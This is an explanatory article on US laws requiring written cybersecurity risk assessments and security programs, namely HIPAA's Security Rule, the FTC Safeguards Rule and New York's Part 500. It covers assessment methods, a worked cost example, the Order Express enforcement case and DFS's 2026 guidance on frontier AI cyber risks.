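# Legally required cybersecurity programs and written risk assessments for firms

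## What the laws require and whom they cover

Several laws require firms to assess the risks to their data and computer systems, put the findings in writing, and base their protections on them. The United States has three main examples. The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) covers electronic health information. The Safeguards Rule, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), covers financial firms other than banks. New York's Part 500 regulation (23 NYCRR Part 500) covers firms licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS).

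A few terms recur in all of these laws. A risk assessment is a firm's documented study of what could harm its data or systems, how likely that is and how bad it would be; the term in HIPAA is "risk analysis". A safeguard is a single protective measure, which may be technical, like encryption, or organizational, like staff training. A security program is the set of policies, people and safeguards a firm uses to protect its information, as set out in writing.

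Security in these rules covers more than secrecy. The federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists three aims in its *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule*: confidentiality (no unauthorized person gets the data), integrity (nobody alters or destroys it without authority) and availability (authorized people can use it when they need it). Ransomware, which locks a firm out of its own files until it pays, makes data unavailable even if the attacker never reads it. When the FTC revised its rule in 2021, industry groups argued that mere disruption of a system lay outside the agency's authority. The FTC disagreed, replying in *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021) that disruption often threatens the integrity of customer information, and that an attacker who can encrypt a firm's files might have copied them as well.

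### A duty to plan

All three rules set out much the same steps. The firm identifies and records its risks, chooses safeguards to match, checks whether they work, and revises the program when its business or the threats change. The HIPAA text, *Administrative safeguards* (2021) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an "accurate and thorough assessment" and then measures that reduce the risks "to a reasonable and appropriate level". The firm can act on the result without a regulator's prior approval. The regulator usually reads the documents later, in an examination or after a breach, and then decides whether the firm did enough.

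*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) named this approach and compared it with two more familiar ones. A government can intervene when a firm plans, when it acts, or when the results appear. Technology-based regulation applies when the firm acts, and prescribes a device or procedure. Performance-based regulation sets a result that the firm must reach or avoid, and leaves the means open. Management-based regulation applies when the firm plans. The firm must analyze its hazards and write its own rules, and the government sets only general criteria for what the plan should contain. For a hospital, a technology rule might require encryption on every laptop, and a performance rule might cap the number of patient records it may lose in a year. A management rule would require the hospital to work out how it could lose records and then act to reduce those risks.

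Regulators applied the method to physical hazards before they applied it to computers. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, US agencies sought new ways to prevent chemical accidents. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration began to require firms to analyze what could go wrong in each hazardous process and to write operating procedures based on that analysis. The Department of Agriculture took a similar approach to meat and poultry plants in 1996. Its inspectors had relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which does little to detect microbes, so the department required each plant to identify the points on its line where it could control contamination and to set a limit for each.

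Such laws differ in how strictly they require a firm to follow its own plan. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, another of Coglianese and Lazer's cases, requires large users to write a plan for using less but doesn't require them to follow it. The security rules are stricter. A hospital that identifies a serious risk and does nothing about it violates the HIPAA rule, even if its risk analysis was good.

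According to Coglianese and Lazer, the government can set a performance standard where it can measure harm at low cost, and it can prescribe technology where firms resemble each other and their technology is stable. The case for management-based regulation, which requires firms to plan, is strongest where neither condition holds, and cybersecurity looks like such a field. A clinic and a national insurer run different systems, and both will have replaced much of their equipment within ten years. Harm is also a poor measure of effort, because a year without a known breach may reflect good security, luck, or an undetected intruder.

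In practice, the regimes mix general and specific requirements. The FTC and DFS now require some specific safeguards, including multi-factor authentication, a login that needs a second proof of identity besides a password.

### Where the three regimes came from

Neither of the two federal statutes was mainly about security. Congress wrote the relevant part of HIPAA to encourage the electronic exchange of health information, and asked HHS for security standards to go with it. The statute required HHS to consider the cost of security measures and the needs of small and rural providers. HHS published a draft in August 1998 and received about 2,350 comments. Its Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) issued the final rule, *Health Insurance Reform* (2003), in February 2003, and most organizations had until April 2005 to comply. HHS delegated authority over the rule to its Office for Civil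 Rights (OCR) in 2009, according to HHS's history of the rule, and OCR enforces it today. An overhaul has been pending since January 2025, when HHS published *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). In February 2026, HHS still described the older version as being in effect.

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 removed barriers between banking and other business. It also required the FTC and several other federal agencies to each set security standards for the financial firms under their jurisdiction. The FTC published its *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* in May 2002, and they took effect a year later. The agency made them more detailed in 2021 and added a duty to report certain breaches in 2023.

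The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) issued Part 500 under its existing powers in the state's Financial Services Law. The draft, *Cybersecurity Requirements for Financial Services Companies*, opens with the "ever-growing threat" from nation-states, terrorist organizations and criminals. The final regulation took effect in March 2017 and made New York the first state to mandate cybersecurity standards across its financial sector, according to amNewYork's *Final phase for NY cybersecurity regulation* (2025). DFS amended it heavily in November 2023 and phased in the changes over two years. The last changes took effect on November 1, 2025, the National Law Review reported. They require multi-factor authentication for everyone who uses a firm's systems and written procedures for keeping a complete inventory of those systems.

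### Who is covered, and for what

HHS's summary, the FTC's guide for businesses, and the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* describe the current coverage of the three regimes, except for the grace period for small health plans, which comes from the 2003 rule.

| | HIPAA Security Rule | FTC Safeguards Rule | Part 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Health plans, clearinghouses, most health care providers, and their contractors | Non-bank financial firms, e.g. mortgage brokers, payday lenders, debt collectors, tax preparers | Anyone who operates under a New York banking, insurance or financial services license |
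| **Protected information** | Identifiable health information, electronic only | Customers' nonpublic personal information, electronic or paper | Electronic personal, health and sensitive business information, and the systems that hold it |
| **Enforcer** | OCR | FTC | DFS |
| **Relief for small firms** | No exemption; small health plans got one extra year at the start | Fewer than 5,000 consumers: no written risk assessment, incident response plan or annual board report | Fewer than 20 staff, or under $7.5 million in revenue, or under $15 million in assets: no chief information security officer, penetration tests, encryption policy or incident response plan |

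HIPAA coverage depends on who holds the data. The rule covers providers that send health information electronically in certain standard transactions, such as insurance claims, and all clearinghouses, which convert such transactions between formats. Some commenters on the 1998 draft asked HHS to extend the rule to everyone involved in health care, but the department replied in 2003 that the statute did not extend that far. A researcher on a hospital's staff must therefore follow the rule, while an outside researcher who lawfully receives the same records need not. The 2003 rule bound contractors, called "business associates," only through their contracts with hospitals and insurers. Congress made them directly liable in 2009, and HHS wrote the change into the rule in 2013. The regulated group now ranges from a single medical transcriptionist to a large cloud provider.

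The FTC's Safeguards Rule classifies businesses by what they do, so a retailer that issues its own credit card is a "financial institution", as is a real estate appraiser. Since the 2021 amendments, the term has also included "finders", companies that bring together buyers and sellers who then negotiate the deal themselves. A firm must protect records it receives from other financial institutions as well as those of its own customers, so the rule also applies to debt collectors. Banks and federally insured credit unions answer to their own regulators instead.

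Part 500 applies regardless of who else regulates the firm, so its coverage overlaps with both federal rules. A health maintenance organization with a New York license has to satisfy both OCR and DFS, and a New York mortgage broker has to satisfy both the FTC and DFS. Part 500 also covers New York branches of foreign banks. It is the only one of the three rules that protects a firm's own confidential business information. Its definition of nonpublic information includes business information whose theft or alteration would materially harm the firm, even if no customer's name appears in it.

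The FTC and New York's DFS treat small firms in nearly opposite ways. The FTC exempts firms below its threshold from the written risk assessment because of the burden its new requirements put on small businesses, though these firms must still assess their risks in some way. DFS exempts small firms from many other requirements but still requires the assessment, a security program, limits on access to data, and oversight of vendors. The New York approach fits the logic of these laws better, since the rest of the program is supposed to follow from the assessment. In 2023, DFS raised its staff threshold from 10 to 20 and ended small firms' exemption from multi-factor authentication, which they now need at least for remote access and privileged accounts. HHS has no small-firm threshold and lets every organization consider its size and the cost of a measure when choosing safeguards.

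DFS places extra duties, including independent audits, on larger firms, which it calls class A companies. These have at least $20 million in annual revenue and, counting affiliates, either more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in revenue.

### Why firms write their own programs

The first reason the agencies gave when they issued the rules was that the firms varied widely. HHS concluded from public comments that the organizations were "so varied in terms of installed technology, size, resources, and relative risk" that no single solution could suit them all. DFS made the same argument about banks and insurers in slides for the Privacy + Security Academy's *NY DFS Amended Cybersecurity Regulation Overview* (2024).

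Many of those who wrote to HHS also feared that specific requirements would go out of date and might even hold technology back, and the department framed its standards in terms "as generic as possible". Before the FTC issued its rule in 2002, some commenters instead asked it to list the categories of threat that a firm must consider. It refused because of the "ever-changing nature of the relevant risks". In the introduction to Part 500, which the vendor Digital Edge (2017) reprinted, DFS calls for minimum standards that are not "overly prescriptive".

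Both reasons come from a gap in knowledge between regulators and firms. A regulator in Washington or Albany does not know which of a clinic's old servers still holds patient files, but the clinic can find out. HHS wrote that an organization can determine the right means of compliance only by assessing its own risks. Coglianese and Lazer accept that firms usually know more, and add that managers may be more willing to follow rules they wrote themselves.

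But a firm that knows about a risk may not want to pay to remove it. Coglianese and Lazer point out that firms lack the motive to spend money on the public's behalf, or to reveal what they know. If a thief copies a hospital's records, the patients bear part of the loss, and a hospital that counts only its own share will plan for too little security. The method's benefits therefore depend on whether the regulator can make firms plan with the public in mind and then carry out their plans. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash conclude that the method can help, but that its results are unlikely to be significant or reliable enough for environmental protection to rest mainly on it.

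General rules are also harder for the regulator to enforce. Some commenters on the 1998 draft wanted HHS to remove all the detailed instructions under its standards. The department declined because the remaining standards would be "too general to understand, apply effectively, and enforce consistently".

Other regulators and legislatures have nonetheless adopted similar requirements. By the time the FTC finished its rule in 2002, the federal banking agencies had issued similar guidelines and the Securities and Exchange Commission had its own safeguards rule. Massachusetts requires a written security program from businesses that hold its residents' personal information. The national association of state insurance commissioners has drafted a model law for states to adopt, California has rules on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, and the European Union's NIS2 directive imposes risk-management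 duties on firms in sectors such as energy and transport. The newest laws require large AI developers to write down how they protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model.

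## The written risk assessment

OCR's online guidance on the HIPAA risk assessment leaves the method open but lists elements that every assessment must contain. It draws on guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes security guidelines. Only federal agencies have to follow them, though HHS treats them as the industry standard. OCR's page still cites NIST's *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (2002), which NIST withdrew in September 2012. Its replacement, *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, covers the process in more detail.

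### From an inventory to a ranking

An organization starts by finding its data, because the later steps will miss anything it overlooks, such as an old backup drive. The assessment has to cover all the electronic health information the organization creates, receives, maintains or transmits, whether it is on a network of servers, a single workstation or a portable drive. Staff can find this information through interviews and by reviewing documents and past projects, and they must record where it is. The guidance also suggests asking what information vendors and consultants hold.

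The organization then identifies the threats to that data and the weaknesses that would let them do harm. HHS uses "vulnerability" for a flaw in a system or procedure, and "threat" for the potential of a person or thing to exploit that flaw or trigger it by accident. Threats include floods, power failures, intruders and employees who type in the wrong data. A vulnerability may be a technical flaw, such as a badly configured server, or a missing policy. The organization has to plan only for threats it can reasonably anticipate. For deliberate attacks, NIST recommends judging what attackers can do, what they want, and whether they are likely to target this organization.

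The HHS guidance and the newer NIST guide differ on how to match threats with weaknesses. HHS asks for a record of every combination, with an estimate of its likelihood. NIST warns that pairing them one to one can become unworkable because there are so many threats and a single attack may use several weaknesses. It prefers scenarios, which trace an attack from start to finish. In one such scenario, an attacker tricks a nurse into revealing a password, logs in from outside because the system requires only a password, and reaches the billing records because no internal barrier separates them from email. An assessor who rated these weaknesses separately might consider each one minor.

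The organization then reviews its existing safeguards, recording which ones it has and whether staff have configured them properly and use them. These findings affect the ratings that follow, because an attack is less likely to succeed against a well-defended system.

NIST divides likelihood into the chance that an attack or accident happens and the chance that it then causes harm. The assessor rates each on a five-level scale from very low to very high and combines the ratings using a table. For example, an attack that is almost certain to happen but unlikely to do damage gets an overall rating of moderate. For accidents, NIST ties the levels to frequencies, so "low" means less than once a year but more than once in ten years. For attacks, it defines them only with phrases such as "somewhat likely". NIST notes that these ratings are scores based on evidence and judgment, not probabilities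 in the statistical sense.

Impact has a similar scale. At the moderate level, an organization can still perform its main functions but much less effectively. At the high level, it might be unable to perform one of them, or people might suffer life-threatening injuries. NIST counts harm to individuals, to other organizations and to the country. The HHS guidance defines risk more narrowly, by the "resulting impact on the organization". An assessor who took that phrase literally could leave out patients' losses.

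Likelihood and impact determine the level of risk, and the organization lists corrective actions for each level. HHS suggests averaging the two ratings as one way to combine them, while NIST leaves the formula to the organization. The choice of formula can greatly change a risk's ranking. On NIST's ten-point scale, a very low likelihood scores 0 and a very high impact scores 10. Averaging them gives 5, a moderate risk, but multiplying them gives 0, which would put the risk at the bottom of the list.

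The organization must document its risk assessment, in any format, and use it to decide what to fix. OCR and another HHS office offer a free tool to help small and medium-sized practices do the assessment. NIST has also revised its HIPAA guide with OCR's help, according to its *Just Published* notice. HHS warns that no single method guarantees compliance.

NIST cautions that risk assessments are "often not precise instruments of measurement", and that experts can rate the same facts quite differently unless the organization clearly defines each rating level. The starting point can also bias the result. An assessor who begins with likely attackers may miss a risk that would have been obvious to someone who began with the most valuable data. NIST's remedies are to write down the reason for each rating and to repeat the analysis from another starting point.

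### What the three rules demand

None of the three rules goes into this much detail.

| | HIPAA Security Rule | FTC Safeguards Rule | Part 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | "Accurate and thorough" | Identifies "reasonably foreseeable" risks and judges whether safeguards are sufficient | "Sufficient to inform the design" of the security program |
| **Criteria the firm must write** | None listed | How it rates risks; how it judges its systems and existing safeguards; how it will reduce or accept each risk | The same three |
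| **Updates** | As needed, with no fixed interval | "Periodically" | At least once a year, and after certain changes |
| **Left to the firm** | Method, scales, format, timing | Method, scales, content of the criteria, timing | Method, scales, content of the criteria |

The HIPAA text is the shortest. Its sentence on risk analysis in the Code of Federal Regulations requires an "accurate and thorough" assessment of risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic health information, without further detail. This leaves the organization free to choose how to do the assessment, but it also lets OCR decide afterward that the assessment wasn't thorough enough.

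The FTC began with a similarly general rule. Its original text, *§ 314.4 Elements* (2003) in the Code of Federal Regulations, required firms to identify reasonably foreseeable risks in each relevant area of their operations and to judge whether their safeguards were sufficient. The 2021 revision kept that duty and added the three written criteria. The current version is *§ 314.4 Elements* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

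New York had required nearly the same criteria since 2017, under *§ 500.9* (2017) in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations. Part 500 requires them in the policies and procedures that govern the assessment, while the FTC requires them in the assessment itself. Both rules let a firm accept a risk instead of reducing it, if the firm has written down how it makes that decision. An examiner can then compare the firm's choices with its stated criteria, which is harder under HIPAA.

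Part 500 originally defined a risk assessment circularly, as the assessment that Part 500 required. In 2023 the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) redefined it as the process of "identifying, estimating and prioritizing cybersecurity risks", closely following NIST's definition. The new definition includes risks to customers, consumers, other organizations and critical infrastructure, so a New York insurer that counts only its own losses does not meet it. DFS also requires the assessment to consider the particular risks of the firm's business, the information it holds, the systems it uses, and how well its existing safeguards work.

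None of the three rules gives figures for the likelihood of a breach at a typical firm, the cost of a lost record, or an acceptable level of risk.

### How one estimate can decide the outcome

An invented example shows how much depends on the numbers a firm picks. A clinic holds 40,000 patient records. It assumes that a breach would expose all of them and cost $50 a record, or $2 million in total, and it puts the chance of a breach at 20% a year. The expected loss is the cost of a breach multiplied by its chance:

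40,000 × $50 × 0.20 = $400,000 a year

In any one year the clinic would lose either nothing or $2 million, and $400,000 is the average over many years. Multi-factor authentication would cost $30,000 a year, and the clinic estimates that it would cut the chance of a breach to 4%. The expected loss would then fall to $80,000 a year.

Now suppose the assessor had started from a chance of 1%. The safeguard still removes four-fifths of the risk and still costs the same.

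| | Starting chance 20% | Starting chance 1% |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected yearly loss without the safeguard** | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| **Chance of a breach with the safeguard** | 4% | 0.2% |
| **Expected yearly loss with the safeguard** | $80,000 | $4,000 |
| **Yearly saving** | $320,000 | $16,000 |
| **Yearly cost of the safeguard** | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| **Net result** | $290,000 gain | $14,000 loss |

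Multi-factor authentication is well worth its cost under the first estimate but looks like a waste of money under the second, even though the clinic, its records and the safeguard are the same. It breaks even at a starting chance of just under 1.9%.

The clinic can't easily find out which estimate is right. Even if the true chance of a breach were 20% a year, it would have about a one-in-three chance of going five years without one, so a clean record proves little. NIST's guide doesn't settle the matter either. For skilled and persistent attackers, where the uncertainty is greatest, it describes approaches ranging from assuming an attack is certain to come eventually to assuming that an event nobody has observed is unlikely. A clinic that wanted to avoid the expense could choose the second assumption and cite NIST. The HIPAA rule requires an accurate assessment, and OCR could challenge a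 figure of 1%, but it would probably see the figure only after something had gone wrong.

The cost per record matters too. If the $50 covers only the clinic's own expenses, and each breach costs patients another $50 a record in fraud and wasted time, the full loss is $4 million. At a 1% chance, the safeguard would then save $32,000 a year and be worth buying. The four-fifths reduction is also a guess, and the real one could be smaller. NIST points out that attackers respond to new defenses by changing their targets or methods, so an intruder stopped by the new login might get in through a vendor's account instead.

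Many assessments contain no dollar figures because HHS accepts ratings in words, which make the same choice harder to see. If the clinic used NIST's frequency scale for accidents, a 20% yearly chance would rate as "low", while 4% and 1% would both rate as "very low". Yet the safeguard is worth its cost to this clinic at a starting chance of 4% but not at 1%.

### Order Express: an assessment that did not count

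DFS addressed the quality of a risk assessment in a case involving Order Express, a small licensed money transmitter. They settled the case on August 5, 2026, through a consent order, in which a firm accepts a penalty or duties from a regulator without a trial. In September 2022, the company had trouble connecting to its servers and found that ransomware had encrypted just over half of them. It notified DFS, which opened an investigation.

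Order Express had the small-firm exemption because its yearly revenue was less than $7.5 million, but it still had to conduct a risk assessment. It had done one every year. The assessment covered operational and information technology risks, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *NYDFS settles with money transmitter for $250K over alleged cybersecurity regulation violations* (2026). But DFS found that the company hadn't considered cybersecurity threats specific to itself or judged whether its existing safeguards were adequate, both of which Part 500 expressly requires.

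DFS charged three violations:

- The risk assessment was not sufficient to inform the design of the security program (section 500.9(a)).
- The security program was not based on an adequate risk assessment, or designed to identify and assess risks to nonpublic information (section 500.2(b)).
- The company lacked adequate written policies on system and network security (section 500.3(g)). Its policies on patches, the fixes that software makers issue for known flaws, covered only a few of the outside products it used.

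The second charge follows from the first because Part 500 requires firms both to assess their risks and to base their programs on the assessment. DFS reasoned that a program can't meet the second duty if the assessment fails the first. The legal blog Data Protection Report quotes the order on this point and advises firms to expect the same treatment. DFS had already enforced the second duty against EyeMed, a vision insurer where nine employees shared one password to a mailbox without multi-factor authentication. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit lists seven violations in the EyeMed order, starting with the failure to base the program on the risk assessment.

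This may punish one failing twice. A firm that writes an excellent assessment and then ignores it violates only the duty to base its program on the assessment. But a firm that writes a poor assessment seems to violate both duties, because on DFS's reasoning this makes the program unlawful even if the firm happened to buy good safeguards. That is harsh, but it fits the design of the rule. If a firm hasn't studied its own risks, neither it nor its regulator can know whether its safeguards suit them. The charges also don't require DFS to show that a better assessment would have stopped the ransomware.

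Order Express agreed to pay $250,000. According to Orrick, DFS took into account the company's cooperation, its size and limited revenue, and the repairs it had made. MLex's *Order Express agrees to pay New York DFS $250,000 over cybersecurity deficiencies* (2026) instead reports that the company agreed to make the repairs. The sum is small by DFS standards, but Data Protection Report calculates from the exemption limit that it was more than 3.3% of the company's yearly revenue.

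In an earlier, simpler case, the mortgage company Residential Mortgage Services paid $1.5 million in 2021 after a routine examination. DFS alleged that the company had done no risk assessment and had failed to properly investigate and report an email break-in (Goodwin, 2021). Most of OCR's settlements over missing analyses are also of this simpler type. Order Express did have a document, and DFS judged it by its contents. DFS is therefore unlikely to accept a template that would fit any money transmitter.

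### When an assessment goes out of date

A risk assessment goes out of date as the firm and its attackers change. HHS calls for an ongoing process but sets no interval, noting that some organizations repeat the analysis every year and others every two or three years, depending on their circumstances. It also says organizations should reassess after a security incident, a change of ownership, or turnover among key staff, and when they plan to bring in new technology. The FTC requires further assessments "periodically" and tells firms to adjust their programs after any material change in their operations.

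Part 500 has been the strictest on timing since the 2023 amendment. A firm must review and update its assessment at least once a year, and whenever "a change in the business or technology" materially changes its cyber risk. A merger or a move to a new cloud provider would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether the rule covers a change in the technology that attackers use, which can raise a firm's risk even if nothing inside the firm changes.

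DFS addressed that situation on May 21, 2026, in two letters to the firms it regulates. One advised their chief information security officers about frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems. DFS warned that some of these models make it faster and easier to find weaknesses in computer systems and ways to exploit them, and that the models might soon become broadly available. It recommended that firms review and update their risk assessments to reflect the threat, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026).

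The other letter covered any "heightened cybersecurity threat environment". According to Insurance Journal's *New York Issues Cybersecurity Tips for a ‘Heightened Threat’ Climate With AI* (2026), DFS defines this as a period when risks are significantly elevated and therefore highly likely to affect a firm's systems, information or operations. Geopolitical events can cause such a period, as can technological developments that materially change cyber risk. DFS gave the release of frontier AI models as its example of such a development.

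By then the threat was already real. Davis Wright Tremaine points to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which could find software flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades and write working attacks on them. Earlier that month, Google's threat researchers had for the first time identified an attacker using an AI-developed technique to exploit an unpublished flaw.

The advice affects nearly every step of the assessment. Firms should map the outside suppliers and software they depend on, which extends the inventory. They should consider replacing outdated systems, according to Orrick's *NYDFS issues dual advisories on ‘frontier AI’ cybersecurity risks* (2026). They should also reconsider how serious each known flaw is and how fast they fix it, because attackers may now need less time to exploit it. A patching schedule that an assessor rated adequate a year earlier may now be too slow. DFS also advises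 firms to check whether their monitoring can keep up with faster attacks and whether people test AI-written code before the firm uses it.

A firm can update its risk assessment without redoing all of it. NIST describes targeted assessments that answer one narrow question, such as what new risks a newly discovered threat creates. A firm could use one to identify which of its ratings were based on the assumption that attackers were slow or unskilled, and revise only those.

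Neither letter created new legal duties, as DFS stated in both, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig observes in *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks* that DFS guidance tends to become the benchmark in later examinations and enforcement. It expects examiners to ask for an updated risk assessment early on, and advises firms to record their reasons when they decline a recommendation. Law firms have an interest in worrying their clients, but the text of Part 500 supports this advice. It requires a yearly review whatever the letters' status, and a firm that left frontier AI out of its next review would have trouble arguing that it had considered evolving threats. The letters also apply to firms with a small-company exemption, so a business the size of Order Express can't ignore them.

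Such an update could change the decision for the clinic in the example. At a 1% yearly chance of a breach, multi-factor authentication cost more than it saved, and the break-even point was just under 1.9%. Davis Wright Tremaine cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by adversaries using AI rose 89% in a year. If the clinic's risk rose by the same proportion, to 1.89%, the safeguard would just pay for itself. But CrowdStrike's figure covers only attacks by adversaries using AI and isn't specific to clinics, so the clinic would still have to choose its own estimate and write down its reasons.

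## From the assessment to the safeguards: how much the firm may choose

Each of the three rules specifies some safeguards in advance, so a firm's risk assessment does not alone determine which ones it adopts. The rules differ in how many safeguards they specify and in what a firm must do to avoid one.

The clinic from the earlier example could justify going without multi-factor authentication by estimating its yearly chance of a breach at 1%. HIPAA leaves that decision to the clinic, because the Security Rule doesn't mention multi-factor authentication. If the same business were a New York mortgage broker, the FTC and DFS would both require multi-factor authentication, or something as strong, whatever the estimate.

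### HIPAA: "required" and "addressable"

The HIPAA rule, set out in the eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, contains general standards, and every organization must meet all of them. For example, the access control standard requires an organization to let only authorized people and programs into systems that hold health information. Many of the standards also have more detailed instructions, called implementation specifications, each labeled "required" or "addressable".

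The administrative, physical and technical safeguards have 14 required specifications and 22 addressable ones. The required ones include the risk analysis, a data backup plan, and a unique name or number for each user. The addressable ones include automatic logoff, password management, protection from malicious software, procedures for ending a departing employee's access, and encryption.

An organization may use any measures that let it "reasonably and appropriately" carry out the standards and specifications. In choosing them, it must consider its size, complexity and capabilities, its existing technology, the cost of the measures, and how likely and serious the risks are. The rule gives no weights for these factors, so a small practice and OCR can consider all of them and still disagree.

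An organization can decline an addressable specification, but only by following set steps. HHS's *Is the use of encryption mandatory in the Security Rule?* gives "No" as the answer to its own question, and then describes a duty that many organizations would find hard to escape. For encryption, the organization must:

1. Assess whether encryption is a reasonable and appropriate safeguard in its own environment, given how much it would help protect the data.
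2. Encrypt, if the answer is yes.
3. If the answer is no, write down why.
4. Adopt an equivalent alternative, if that would be reasonable and appropriate.

Suppose a clinic keeps patient data on laptops and on an old ultrasound machine that can't run encryption software. The clinic would struggle to justify in writing why the laptops are unencrypted, since staff take them home, which exposes them to theft, and the operating system includes encryption at no extra charge. It has a good reason not to encrypt the images on the ultrasound machine, because it would have to replace the machine to do so. It would record that reason and then look for a substitute for encryption. It might lock the room, disconnect the machine from the internet, and delete images once staff have copied them to an encrypted server.

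Because the last step has its own condition, an organization can lawfully use neither encryption nor an equivalent. It must still meet the access control standard another way and keep its written reasons for six years.

The rule has one encryption specification for stored data and another for data sent over a network. The second calls for encryption "whenever deemed appropriate", with no indication of who decides. The wording is loose enough that a federal appeals court sided with the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in a dispute over unencrypted devices.

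OCR's director, Paula Stannard, told a health technology conference in March 2026 that organizations "treat addressable as optional and just don't do it". According to TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates*, she said this had led to lax security in some instances, especially among small and medium-sized providers. OCR mostly sees organizations that are already in trouble, so her remark doesn't show how common the mistake is. But it does point to a weakness in the design, because until an investigator asks for the documents, outsiders can't tell an organization that skipped the steps from one that followed them and had good reasons.

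### New York's fixed safeguards

The FTC's 2002 rule left firms even more choice than HIPAA did. A firm had to write a security program suited to its size and complexity, its activities and the sensitivity of its data. It had to appoint someone to coordinate the program, design safeguards for the risks it had identified, test the main safeguards, and choose vendors that could protect the data. The rule did not name encryption or any other technology.

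DFS took a different approach in Part 500, which from 2017 required most firms to encrypt nonpublic information, test their defenses every year, and use multi-factor authentication for anyone who connected to their internal networks from outside. But the chief information security officer, the executive in charge of the security program, could approve in writing a substitute for multi-factor authentication that was "reasonably equivalent or more secure".

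DFS's 2023 amendment kept this route but narrowed it. The officer must now review each approved substitute at least once a year. If encrypting stored data is infeasible, a firm may still protect it by other means with the officer's written approval, but it no longer has that option for data it sends over outside networks. The multi-factor authentication requirement now covers everyone who uses any of the firm's systems. Class A companies, the largest firms, must also run software that monitors individual computers for signs of an intruder and collect their security logs in one place, unless the officer approves an equivalent.

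Under HIPAA, a hospital can decline an addressable specification if it can show in writing that the measure was unreasonable for it, and cost can be part of the reason. New York's written approval is stricter, because an insurer that declines multi-factor authentication has to show that its substitute is about as good, even if its own assessment rated the risk as low.

DFS exempts small firms from appointing a chief information security officer, but the amended rule lets a firm use a substitute for multi-factor authentication only if it has such an officer. A small firm that wants this flexibility would apparently have to appoint one anyway.

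### The FTC's 2021 amendments

The FTC modeled its 2021 amendments largely on New York's rule, in places almost word for word. A firm must still base its program on a risk assessment, but the FTC now lists what the program has to include:

- **Access controls** that admit only authorized users and limit each of them to the customer information they need for their work.
- **An inventory** of data, staff, devices, systems and facilities.
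- **Encryption** of all customer information, both stored and in transit over external networks.
- **Secure software**, meaning safe development practices for programs the firm writes and a security check on those it buys.
- **Multi-factor authentication** for anyone who uses any of the firm's information systems.
- **Disposal** of customer information within two years of its last use for the customer, unless the firm has a legitimate reason to keep it.
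- **Change management**, or procedures for adding, removing or altering parts of a system safely.
- **Monitoring and logs** of what users do.
- **Testing**, through either continuous monitoring or a yearly penetration test, in which testers try to break in, plus a scan for known weaknesses at least every six months.
- **Training** for all staff, and enough qualified security personnel.
- **Vendor oversight**, including periodic checks after the firm has signed the contract.
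- **A written incident response plan** that sets out roles, communications, repairs and record-keeping.

A "Qualified Individual" runs the program and reports to the board. The FTC first called this person a chief information security officer, but dropped the title after trade groups objected that such executives could cost more than $100,000 a year. The rule requires no particular degree or experience, and a firm may use an outside contractor.

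Most items on the list specify what a firm must address but let it choose how. A lender must have access controls, for instance, but it decides how they work and can apply stricter ones to more sensitive records. The FTC described only encryption and multi-factor authentication as more prescriptive, and it allowed alternatives to both.

A firm can replace encryption only where encryption is infeasible, and the Qualified Individual must approve "effective" alternative controls. It can replace multi-factor authentication even where that would be feasible, but the substitute must be reasonably equivalent or more secure, and the Qualified Individual must approve it in writing. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the FTC to accept any "effective" substitute for multi-factor authentication too. The agency refused because of how much protection multi-factor authentication gives.

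Insurers in New York worried that regulators would second-guess these approvals after a breach. The FTC confirmed that it would review them in any enforcement action, as it would a firm's other security decisions. The agency wanted a formal decision because otherwise a firm might leave data unencrypted without any substitute protection, perhaps without the person in charge knowing.

The FTC said a firm may still accept a risk and do nothing about it if the chance of harm is very small, the consequences would be minimal, or the cost of a remedy far outweighs its benefit. The car dealers' association objected that a written decision to accept a risk would look bad after a breach. The FTC suggested that a firm worried about this add any explanation it wanted.

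The FTC turned down requests to make firms encrypt traffic inside their own networks, because this would be too expensive and difficult for small firms. It also turned down requests to treat firms that follow an outside standard, such as NIST's framework, as automatically compliant, because it would have had to keep checking that the standard was good enough and investigate whether each firm had followed it.

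Small firms that the FTC's rule exempts from the written risk assessment are also exempt from the testing schedule, but they must still adopt the fixed safeguards, such as encrypting customer data and using multi-factor authentication. For a tax preparer with 300 clients, the rule is therefore more a list of required technology than a duty to plan.

### A divided commission

The FTC adopted the amendments by a 3–2 vote. Chair Lina Khan and Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter explained the majority's reasons, and Commissioners Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson dissented.

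Khan and Slaughter relied heavily on the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit reporting company. By the FTC's account, Equifax took four months to detect the flaw that let the intruders in, because it hadn't set its scanner to check every network. A proper inventory could have prevented that. The FTC also alleged that Equifax left the data of 145 million people unencrypted and monitored its network so poorly that it didn't notice the intruders for months. Two people who reported to different executives shared authority over security, and a congressional committee named this arrangement as a major cause of the breach. Khan and Slaughter matched each failure with a new requirement that might have prevented it or limited the damage.

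They also denied that the rule would overburden small businesses. Firms had been required to have a security program for almost 20 years, they said, so they could compare it with the new list and fill the gaps, and cheap or free tools were available for many of the tasks.

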